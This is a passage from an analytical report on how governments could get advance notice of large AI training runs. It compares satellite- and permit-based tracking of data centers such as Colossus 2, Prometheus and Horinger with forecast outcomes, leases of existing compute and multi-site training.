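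Trackers also disagree about what counts as one site. *Data Centers 2026*, by the newsletter datacenterrichness, reports that SemiAnalysis puts Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, at the top of its list. SemiAnalysis adds up several campuses in each area, including one across the state line from Omaha, in Iowa. Epoch AI generally groups only buildings less than 10 kilometres apart, so its Omaha entry is far down its own ranking. Neither method is wrong, but a law or warning system that refers to "the largest data center" would need to specify how far apart buildings can be and still count as one site.

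### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Outside the United States, analysts often have no detailed permits to work from. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. An official ceremony in October 2023 marked the start of land clearing in three zones. Only two of the zones later received enough cooling for AI chips, so an analyst who had counted all the buildings at the start would have overestimated the site's size.

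Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling towers to estimate when buildings began operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In June 2025, the towers of Building 1 showed these smears and the building looked complete, so Epoch AI counted it as operating, 20 months after the ceremony. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from the same towers. There was no vapour above Building 4, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as operating until May.

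Building 2 also had a written source, a local government announcement that it had completed a "completion acceptance filing" in about September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers and estimated that the building would open in late December. The announcement therefore gave about three months' notice, although the shell had been visible since February 2025.

Epoch AI's latest forecast extends to February 2028, when it expects Building 6 to open. It averaged two estimates of the construction time, one from the earlier Horinger buildings and one from a similar Huawei campus at Wuhu. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will install about 76,000, because only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly occupied. Overhead images could not have shown the capacity or the occupancy rate. According to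 an unconfirmed report, the campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI projects only the buildings it has physical evidence for.

In November 2026 the campus had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its computing power at 7% of that of xAI's Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's data, Abilene gets about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient than Huawei's.

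The estimates for Wuhu show how easily the last step can go wrong. On November 6, when the size of the buildings was no longer much in doubt, Epoch AI reduced its estimate of the site's computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed that the site ran on about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips, but now thought that it held a mixture of four types, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

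### Testing the forecasts of November 2025

In November 2025 Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later entries give IT power, which the table converts to facility power using a default peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon's site at New Carlisle, a default of 1.4 for Colossus 2, and the site's own ratio of 1.43 for Abilene. It is unclear whether 1.2 or 1.4 fits Fayetteville and Prometheus, so the table gives a range for each.

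| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate of IT power | Facility power | Date of 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW from March 2026 | 1,090 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW from June 2026 | 1,320 MW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 ("borderline") | 636 MW from June 2026 | 760–890 MW | None projected | Not reached |
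| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW in November 2026 | 810–950 MW | January to July 2027 (projected) | 8–14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW from November 2026 | 1,180 MW | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |

None of the five sites passed 1 GW on time. Three were two to four months late, Prometheus will be at least eight months late if the current projection is right, and Fayetteville may never reach it. Some lateness was to be expected, because Epoch AI defines each milestone as the earliest point at which a site is likely to have reached it. The forecast date is therefore better read as the start of a window. Adding four months would have been about right for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

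The conversion could change one of the results, New Carlisle's. That campus cools its computers with outside air, which may need less power than Epoch AI's default assumes. If its true ratio were below 1.1, the campus would have passed 1 GW only when the next two buildings opened in October, nine months late. No plausible ratio would change the result at Fayetteville, where it would have to be nearly 1.6. Two more buildings are under construction there, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

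Prometheus missed its date because the gas plants meant to power it weren't ready, although many of its tents had roofs by May 2026. Observers misjudged how much of the site was already running, as well as when it would be ready. In June, Epoch AI reported that Prometheus had become the world's most powerful AI data center in late May, with 760,000 H100e. By October, Epoch AI had cut its figure for that date to 419,000, so the June estimate was about 1.8 times the revised one. An official acting on the June estimate would have been responding to computers that were not yet running.

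As that revision shows, a weakness of the test is that the same organisation supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it consistently overestimated the power of a certain cooling unit, for example, both numbers would be wrong but might still agree.

Company statements provide some independent checks. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, confirming that the campus was still below 1 GW of facility power two months after the forecast date. For Colossus 2, the parent company SpaceX gave chip numbers and server power in a filing for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* used the filing to estimate 946 MW of IT power, while the cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 MW, roughly 10% less. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings then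 open at New Carlisle. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives October 2025 as the opening of the Fayetteville site, matching Epoch AI's estimate. These statements support the size estimates better than the estimated dates on which sites passed 1 GW, which no company has announced.

The forecasts did much better at identifying the sites. According to Epoch AI, the five sites it named were still, a year later, the five largest AI data centers it had found, measured by IT power. Its size forecast for the largest, Colossus 2, was also close. In November 2025 it expected the site to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and by late November 2026 the estimate was 1.475 million.

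Small errors in dates still matter because the sites are growing so quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a four-month error in the next record-holder's opening date makes the forecast size of the record wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which is as large as the usual error in estimating power from cooling units.

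### The next record

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no data center would have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected three sites to exceed Colossus 2: Google's Goodnight campus in October 2027, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips; a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November, with 3.5 million; and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, with 3.7 million. A government using this projection would know for more than a year where the largest site was and which ones might come next.

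The projection can't be fully tested until late 2027, but it has already changed. On October 30 Epoch AI cut the projected computing power at Cedar Rapids by almost 40%, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. At the same time, it named Meta as the likely owner of the chips, a guess it labels speculative, and replaced many of the Nvidia Rubin chips in its estimate with older ones.

Colossus 2 is also expected to grow, to about 1.8 million H100e in early 2027. Neither Goodnight nor Cedar Rapids would be far ahead of that, and the first site with a clear lead could be Hyperion in 2028. Delays at other sites also suggest that a clear lead could come later. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

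But Colossus 2 has also grown sooner than expected. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected no increase from 946 MW before February 2027. By late November, it had raised its estimate of operating capacity to 1,246 MW. The additional 300 MW, which supports about 360,000 H100e, came about three months earlier than projected.

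## Modular construction, converted buildings and faster openings

Colossus 2 grew so quickly partly because its owner, xAI, took over an existing warehouse and brought in its own power plant. Other developers put chips in tents, or order cooling and power equipment in factory-made blocks. Each method shortens the wait for power, a building or fit-out, and most also remove or delay some of the evidence that observers rely on.

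### What each method shortens

Converting a factory or warehouse almost eliminates the wait for a building. The developer still has to do the fit-out, but satellite images won't show a steel frame going up or a new roof from which analysts can count Epoch AI's 150 days. A developer who takes over a cryptocurrency mine can also keep its grid connection, which already supplies many megawatts, so there may be no new application for officials to read. But the fit-out is a bigger job, because mines usually have simple air cooling that is too weak for AI racks.

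Factory-made modules shorten the fit-out. Workers assemble pumps, switchgear and cooling equipment into large units in a factory while others prepare the site, rather than waiting until the site is ready. Eusterman (2026), in *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months*, claims that building this way takes less than half as long as the average traditional build. Giga sells these data centers, which is a reason to discount the claim, as is DataOne's failure to keep its four-month promise in New Jersey. Because modules arrive nearly complete, observers have less time to see equipment accumulate outside a building.

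Developers use mobile turbines and batteries to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The turbines come on trailers, often from a rental company that already owns them, and the batteries absorb the abrupt swings in demand that AI training causes. Where regulators treat the trailers as temporary equipment, the developer needs no air permit before switching them on, so analysts have no permit to read. The turbines are still easy to see from above.

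Some developers prepare land, a substation and even buildings before they have a tenant, as IREN did with its substation at Sweetwater. When an AI company signs a lease at such a site, most of the lead time has already passed. Observers can still see the capacity coming as early as they would at other sites, but they may not learn who will use it until the tenant signs, shortly before the opening.

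### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100s online in Memphis, Tennessee. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024). The investment firm BOND quotes xAI as saying that others had told it to expect 24 months. Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist. Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* later misreported those 19 days as the time taken to build the whole data center.

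Satellite images support the figure of 122 days for work on the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction, a new road, to April 24, 2024, 131 days before Musk's post. About 25,000 of the chips were running by August 11.

The count leaves out a good deal of work done before April. xAI had already found the building, a 750,000-square-foot former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to construct a shell. It had probably also ordered the chips, since they usually take half a year to arrive.

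Work on the site's power and cooling continued after the 122 days. The grid connection reached 150 MW only in November 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, and gas generators made up the shortfall. The local health department approved 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, ten months after the opening, and Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025) reports that environmental and civil-rights groups appealed. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, according to *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers. xAI also had to replace temporary cooling equipment. When it removed some chillers in September 2025, before the new cooling towers and a third substation were ready, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's computing power by a quarter for about seven weeks.

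Outsiders had very little notice of Colossus 1. According to Wikipedia, residents, city council members and environmental agencies in Memphis didn't know of the plan beforehand. The first mobile generators arrived in June 2024, two to three months before the opening, according to Cleanview. A new road beside the empty factory could be seen in April, four months before the opening, but nobody could have inferred an AI data center from it.

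### Colossus 2, date by date

xAI's second Memphis site also began with an existing building, a warehouse of about a million square feet that dates from 2023. Epoch AI saw workers start to clear the land beside it on February 28, 2025. By September 8 the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Gas turbines stood a short distance away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, but workers had not fully connected them. By October 19 the connections looked complete, and Epoch AI counts 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100e from that date, 233 days after the clearing began. On the round figures from the first section, this cluster could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. By June 15, 2026, after 472 days, the site had 946 MW and 1.1 million H100e.

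SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, later confirmed in its stock-market filing that the first cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW for the servers. The filing covers contracts from May 2026, so investors couldn't have seen it until at least six months after the cluster opened.

The company reports an even shorter time for Colossus 2 than for Colossus 1. According to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, the company's filing gives 91 days, against an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land. If the cluster opened on October 19, the count began on July 20, almost five months after the clearing started. The benchmark also exaggerates the company's lead, since the first building at Abilene took only 16 months.

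The table shows how much warning each trace of Colossus 2 gave. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Trace | Date | Days before the first cluster | Days before 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | February 28, 2025 | 233 | 472 |
| Memphis utility's document on xAI's power requests | May 2025 | 141–171 | 380–410 |
| Mississippi regulator's letter about the turbines | July 2025 | 80–110 | 319–349 |
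| Turbines in a satellite image | September 8, 2025 | 41 | 280 |
| Published analysis of the site and its turbines | September 16, 2025 | 33 | 272 |
| Air permit for the permanent power plant | March 2026 | None | 76–106 |

The first row is a maximum, because the land cleared beside the warehouse could have been for a larger warehouse. The utility's document is a more realistic starting point and gave less than six months. At that time the utility was studying connections from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and xAI had not submitted a final request. A year later Colossus 2 still had no grid power, according to Cleanview. The document identified the right site, but an observer who waited for the grid connection would have missed the opening.

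*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) is the published analysis, and its subtitle mentioned the turbines and the Mississippi expansion. When it was published, the first cluster was at most five weeks from starting. That count runs to October 19, the date of an image, but the cluster may have started at any time after the September 8 image. All the figures in the third column could therefore be up to 41 days too high.

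The two-state arrangement also made the site harder to track. According to Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* (October 2025), permit approvals in Tennessee slowed after regulators noticed the mobile generators at Colossus 1. Musk then bought an old power plant in Mississippi, where regulators had said they would delay enforcement for a year. An analyst who checked only the Tennessee records would have found a data center with no obvious source of electricity.

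### Meta's tents

Meta's tents at Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, show how little a fast building helps when power is late. They are long fabric halls on an aluminum frame, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed their use to Fast Company. The first five permanent buildings on the campus took two to three years, according to Cleanview. City permits put the start of work on five tents between April and June 2025, and all five were standing by about September. (Cleanview later gave the permit dates as 2026, and Tom's Hardware repeated this, but Epoch AI's images from January 2026 already show the tents with equipment beside them.)

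The first four tents were running by August 31, 2026, 14 to 17 months after work began. That is about half the time needed for the permanent buildings, as Cleanview had predicted, but longer than the one year that Cleanview reported Meta was expecting. Meta spent much of the last year securing power. The local utility had paused new data-center connections, so Meta turned to gas plants beside the tents. Epoch AI saw seven turbines in place in January 2026, more than seven months before the tents started running.

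Other tents have waited longer for power. Five in the north of the campus had roofs by January 2026, but in October Epoch AI did not expect them to get power until the end of November. Another six looked complete in August 2026 and may stand idle until July 2028, when their power plant is due. If they do, the 150-day rule would have put their opening about a year and a half too early.

In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* described Meta's data center tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules beside them and no diesel backup generators. Analysts therefore have no generator permits to examine for these tents.

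Reuters' *Fast tracked power plants fuel AI boom with little public scrutiny* reports that Ohio approved Apollo, a gas power plant for Meta, less than three months after receiving the plans. The draft air permit became public only after construction had started, and the application named the customer as Liames LLC, a Meta subsidiary.

### The dispute over xAI's turbines

The quick start at Colossus 2 depended on an interpretation of clean-air rules that a federal judge has since rejected. Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote in July 2025 that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Under this interpretation, xAI could run them for up to 12 months without air permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite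 position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 and counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint. The state then confirmed 46, Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, and by October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). If there had been a permit, the public would have known the planned number before the first turbine ran.

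On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI and found that the gas turbines at issue were not mobile sources. She had already rejected the Justice Department's request to dismiss the suit on national-security grounds, and on November 30 the government asked permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. She has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP's request for an order against the turbines was still pending in November, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026).

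The lawsuit came six months after the first cluster opened, too late to delay the opening. It could still reduce capacity, because xAI has told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The company plans to replace them with a permitted 1.2 GW power plant by July 2027. That plant is behind schedule, and the state has allowed some of the temporary turbines to run for five more months.

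If the ruling stands, it could make the next project easier to foresee. A developer that needs an air permit for trailer-mounted turbines has to apply before running them, which again produces a public document and adds months to the schedule. But the Mississippi regulator says the ruling does not bind it.

Permit requirements also give governments no warning if the developer ignores them. xAI is converting another warehouse in Southaven, which it calls MACROHARDRR, and work there appears to have begun around the start of 2026. Mississippi's environmental regulator learned of the work only at a meeting in July, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. State officials had announced the $20 billion campus in January, but anyone relying on permits to tell when construction started would have been at least six months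 late. The company expects a fine of up to $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the announced investment.

### Whether others can build as fast

Many developers now want their own power plants. Reuters, using Cleanview's data, counts at least 57 plants proposed or under construction for individual American data centers, with a combined capacity of 73 GW. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* describes xAI's tactic as mainstream.

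Far fewer of these plants are running. Tom's Hardware, also citing Cleanview, reports about 2 GW of operating capacity in 2026, rising to 13 GW by the end of 2027 if current projects stay on schedule. xAI's two sites had about 1.5 GW of gas turbines in May 2026, roughly three-quarters of the operating capacity if the two counts are comparable.

The limited supply of turbines makes it hard for many companies to repeat what xAI did. Waits for some large turbines exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. xAI avoided these waits by renting, but it accounts for 67% of the order book of Solaris, its main rental partner, so a second company could not have rented as much from Solaris at the same time. SpaceX has since agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026)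 reports that the company has started making its own turbine blades.

Labour is scarce too. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at Abilene at over 5,000 and suggests that labour might become the worst shortage. Modules and existing buildings reduce the work on site, but electricians still have to connect everything. These methods also do not increase the supply of chips. In September 2024, Musk expected to double Colossus 1 within a few months, once he could get 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H200s.

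So far xAI is an exception, because it had empty buildings, chips, rented turbines and tolerant regulators all at once. Meta has far more money and copied the light structures and on-site gas power, but still needed over a year. Governments can't ignore the exception, though, because xAI's Colossus 2 has also been the largest AI data center in the world. A warning system based on typical construction times would have failed for the most important site.

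### A faster first phase and a faster campus

Converting an existing building speeds up a project most at the beginning. Between land clearing and its first opening, Colossus 2 gained about 1 MW of IT power per day, about five times Abilene's 0.2 MW. From the first opening to the latest date above for each site, Colossus 2 added about 3 MW per day, less than twice Abilene's 1.8 MW. Later phases need more new construction, including a third building at Colossus 2 that had only half its roof in June 2026.

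Colossus 2 reached 1 GW of facility power within 15 and a half months of land clearing, compared with 29 months at Abilene. Colossus 1 has always been much smaller. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* repeats xAI's statement that it went from 100,000 to 200,000 chips there in about 92 days, but Epoch AI dates 200,000 running chips to February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. xAI may have been counting chips that were installed but not yet working.

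The table compares warning times up to the opening of the first phase, the date that matters to a government worried about the first large training run at a site. The last column subtracts the 12 months that the hypothetical government in the first section needed for its measure. It assumes that the government recognised the project at the first visible work or permit, which is optimistic for a conversion. The third row is calculated for a site that already has power. It allows three months to put up the structure, as Tom's Hardware reports for Meta's tents, and uses Epoch AI's figure of five months for fit-out.

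| Type of build | Warning from first visible work or permit | Warning from a clearer trace | Source or assumption | Usable notice for a 12-month measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build (Abilene, Building 1) | 16 months | 3 months (chillers) | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Modular build, power late (Meta's first tents) | 14–17 months | 7 months (gas turbines) | Cleanview for permits, Epoch AI for turbines and opening | 2–5 months |
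| Modular build, power ready | 8 months | 5 months (finished structure) | Assumed: 3 months plus Epoch AI's 150 days | −4 months |
| Conversion (Colossus 2) | Under 8 months | 6 weeks (gas turbines) | Epoch AI | −4 months |
| Conversion (Colossus 1) | 4 months | 2–3 months (mobile generators) | Epoch AI for first work and opening, Cleanview for generators | −8 months |

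## Training runs on computing capacity that already exists

Even at Colossus 1, workers needed about four months to get a disused factory ready. A developer that already has enough chips in a working data center can start a training run without clearing land, applying for a permit or installing chillers. Construction therefore provides early warning only of runs too large for existing sites.

### How much capacity a run needs

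The size of a run depends on four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = H100e × 1.98 × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Assuming 30% utilisation, one H100e performs about 4.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold needs about 22,000 H100e.

That number of H100s, the chips first installed at Colossus 1, would draw about 30 MW of IT power. The newer chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2 would need about 19 MW for the same run. A developer could therefore do the run in a data center far too small to appear in Epoch AI's database.

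These figures assume that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers. The round figure of 10^15 operations a second in the first section is for 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but take twice as long to process. A developer that used only 16-bit numbers would need either 43,000 H100e or 180 days instead of 90. Outsiders seldom know which precision a developer uses, so all the results below could be off by a factor of two.

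The table applies the formula to larger runs. The last two rows scale up the Grok 4 run by one and two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

| Size of run | H100e needed for 90 days | IT power with Nvidia chips | Existing sites that are large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 22,000 | 19–30 MW | Many, including Horinger (81,000 H100e) |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 108,000 | 93–150 MW | Many, including one building at Abilene (127,000) |
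| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 540,000 | 470–750 MW | At least five, including Prometheus (770,000) |
| 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.7 million | 2.3–3.8 GW | None known |

With the 1.475 million H100e that Epoch AI now counts at Colossus 2, xAI could do almost 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 14 times as much as Grok 4 needed. It could complete the run in the last row in five and a half months, well within the nine months that Epoch AI considers the maximum worthwhile length for a run. The first cluster at Colossus 2, with 278,000 H100e, could complete a smaller run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

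The world has far more computing capacity than any one run needs. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 12 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would have been enough for more than 500 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most of those chips were busy with other work, so their availability for a new run depends on how easily their owners can reassign them.

### Changing what existing chips do

The least visible change is a company moving its own computing capacity from inference, which means running finished models for users, to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025. During that year, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training and half for inference. If it had moved a tenth of its inference capacity to training, it would have gained about 87,000 H100e for training.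 Over 90 days, that capacity could have performed 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four-fifths of the computation used in the Grok 4 run.

Moving chips from inference to training is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Companies may spread inference over many sites, and chips that answer users' questions separately don't need the fast connections that a large training run does. Users might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but these would be a poor warning sign because limits also tighten when a product becomes more popular. For example, Anthropic had imposed strict limits by the spring of 2026 because it could not keep up with demand, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

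A developer can avoid these problems by taking chips from its own experiments. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Research clusters are more likely to have the connections between chips that training needs. Postponing experiments doesn't inconvenience customers or give anyone outside the company a reason to notice.

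Owners can also put better chips into a building they already have. In July 2025, xAI added 30,000 Nvidia B200s at Colossus 1, which raised the site's computing power by 38%, from 200,000 to 276,000 H100e, while IT power rose by only 22%, according to Epoch AI. Replacing old chips can achieve even more. If Google gave its first Omaha building the same chips as the third, and the building could power and cool them, the site would gain about 70,000 H100e without any new construction. Installation can be quick. The cloud company CoreWeave cut the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of that year.

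Renting leaves more of a record because it requires a contract with another company. These contracts usually change slowly. OpenAI reportedly rents the same chips for several years under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI. A developer that needs a lot of capacity at short notice has to find an owner willing to give it up, and hourly rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026.

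### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic found such an owner that month in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, which was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. SpaceX described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, "within the month". Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

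| Date in 2026 | Trace | What an outsider could learn | Days before Anthropic's assumed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | Site, tenant, size and approximate start | 26 |
| May 20 | SpaceX's prospectus | Price, duration and notice period | 12 |
| June 1 | None | (Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic is now using the site) | 0 |
| June 15 | Satellite image | No major change to the data center since February | None |
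| October | Anthropic's prospectus | New contracts and longer minimum terms | None |

The public therefore had at most about 26 days' notice, and less if Anthropic began using some of the chips during May. The hypothetical government that needs 12 months to carry out its measure would have found out about 11 months too late. The satellite image would not have helped even if it had arrived earlier, because the only new feature Epoch AI mentions in it is a set of solar panels next to the building.

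Anthropic leased the site to serve its subscribers, and there is no public evidence that it has trained a model there. It could have, because Colossus 1 can do 10^26 FLOP in about a week and Anthropic also trains its models on Nvidia chips. Even if Colossus 1 runs only inference, moving that work to Memphis could free Anthropic's chips elsewhere for training, and an observer watching only Colossus 1 would see nothing unusual. The site added almost a quarter to the estimated 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

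The contracts have changed since. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029 and expects to have all the promised capacity by December 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in the Russian-language article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Google also rents from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can likewise leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

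In 2027, hundreds of thousands of chips could therefore change users within three months, and outsiders might not learn of it until the new user had started running them. SpaceX and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when they published these terms. A company staying private would not have had to write a prospectus. Short contracts may also be easier to keep out of public filings. When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for leaving them out, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

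The same building can also have several users at once. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. An observer who knew how many chips were there would still need to see the contracts to work out how many each company could use for training.

### Training across several sites

If each of a developer's sites is too small for a training run, the developer can connect some of them. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their results so all the copies change in the same way. The cables between sites are much slower than those inside a data center, and every site must wait for the exchange to finish. Engineers can reduce the wait by exchanging data less often or in smaller amounts, but the model may then learn less from each step.

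Companies talk openly about training a single model across several data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way. When Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation in September 2025, they made an exception for Google, the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Microsoft promotes its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as a single "superfactory", linked by a dedicated network so that they can work on the same job.

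SpaceX has had less success linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers. It ran into delays on the connection and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Each training step has to wait for the slowest chips, so two sites with different generations of hardware can achieve much less together than one would expect from their combined H100e.

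Because of these difficulties, a government can't assume that a company can combine all its computing capacity in one training run, or that its largest possible run is the one that fits into its largest site. Google and Microsoft have the money and experience to train across several sites. Long-distance cables could reveal that two sites are connected, but companies also use such cables for ordinary cloud services.

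### Better algorithms make older sites sufficient

Better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A site that is too small to train a model with that ability today may be large enough in a few years with the same chips.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The improvements identified this way, together with others from the literature, accounted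 for a gain of less than 100 times over the same period, whereas the earlier paper implied a gain of about 22,000 times.

Looking at larger models closed most of that gap. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew with computation. Including this effect brought the explained gain to 6,930 times. Progress therefore looks fast for developers who train very large models and much slower for developers of small ones.

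Colossus 2 has about 5.3 times as much computing power as Colossus 1. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, if each estimated rate continued, before a developer could train a model on Colossus 1 in the same number of days that it takes on all of Colossus 2 today.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Wait until Colossus 1 is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.6 years |
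| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 2.2 times | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | less than 1.5 times | more than 4 years |

The large-model figure is the most relevant to Colossus 1, but it may be too high for the future because much of that gain came from the switch to transformers, which developers can make only once. On the other hand, all three estimates stop in 2023 and leave out whatever developers have learned since. About two years is a reasonable guess, with a wide margin on both sides. A large campus takes about that long to build, so even if a government learned of a new site at groundbreaking, older sites might be able to do much of what had once required the new one by the time it opened.

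### Whether training compute still matters

Some researchers question whether training compute is worth tracking. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models often outperform older, much larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, in which case the small model's own training compute is a poor guide to where its abilities came from.

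This criticism is hard to test with the available data. Epoch AI has only limited information on how much computation the leading companies have used for their models since early 2025. Experiments add to the difficulty, because the final training run may account for only a small part of the computation used to develop a model.

The best reply is that a company that finds a more efficient method can use it on its largest site as well as on an old one, and the larger site will usually produce the better model. Developers act as if they believe this, since they keep building larger sites, which Epoch AI notes make it easier to train more capable models. SpaceX chose to train Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and rented out Colossus 1, although Colossus 1 was large enough to train another Grok 4 in about five weeks.

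This reply is convincing when a company wants to build the world's best model. It doesn't apply to a company that is content to follow a year or two later, or to one that wants a particular dangerous ability at the lowest cost. Either could use an older site, and construction records wouldn't show it.

### What could give notice of a run

For training runs on existing capacity, governments have to rely on people who know what the chips are doing. The developer knows first, because its staff choose the model, reserve the machines and set the start date, often well before anyone else is involved. The developer could give the government useful notice by declaring the run at that stage, but the government would have to trust the declaration or find a way to check it.

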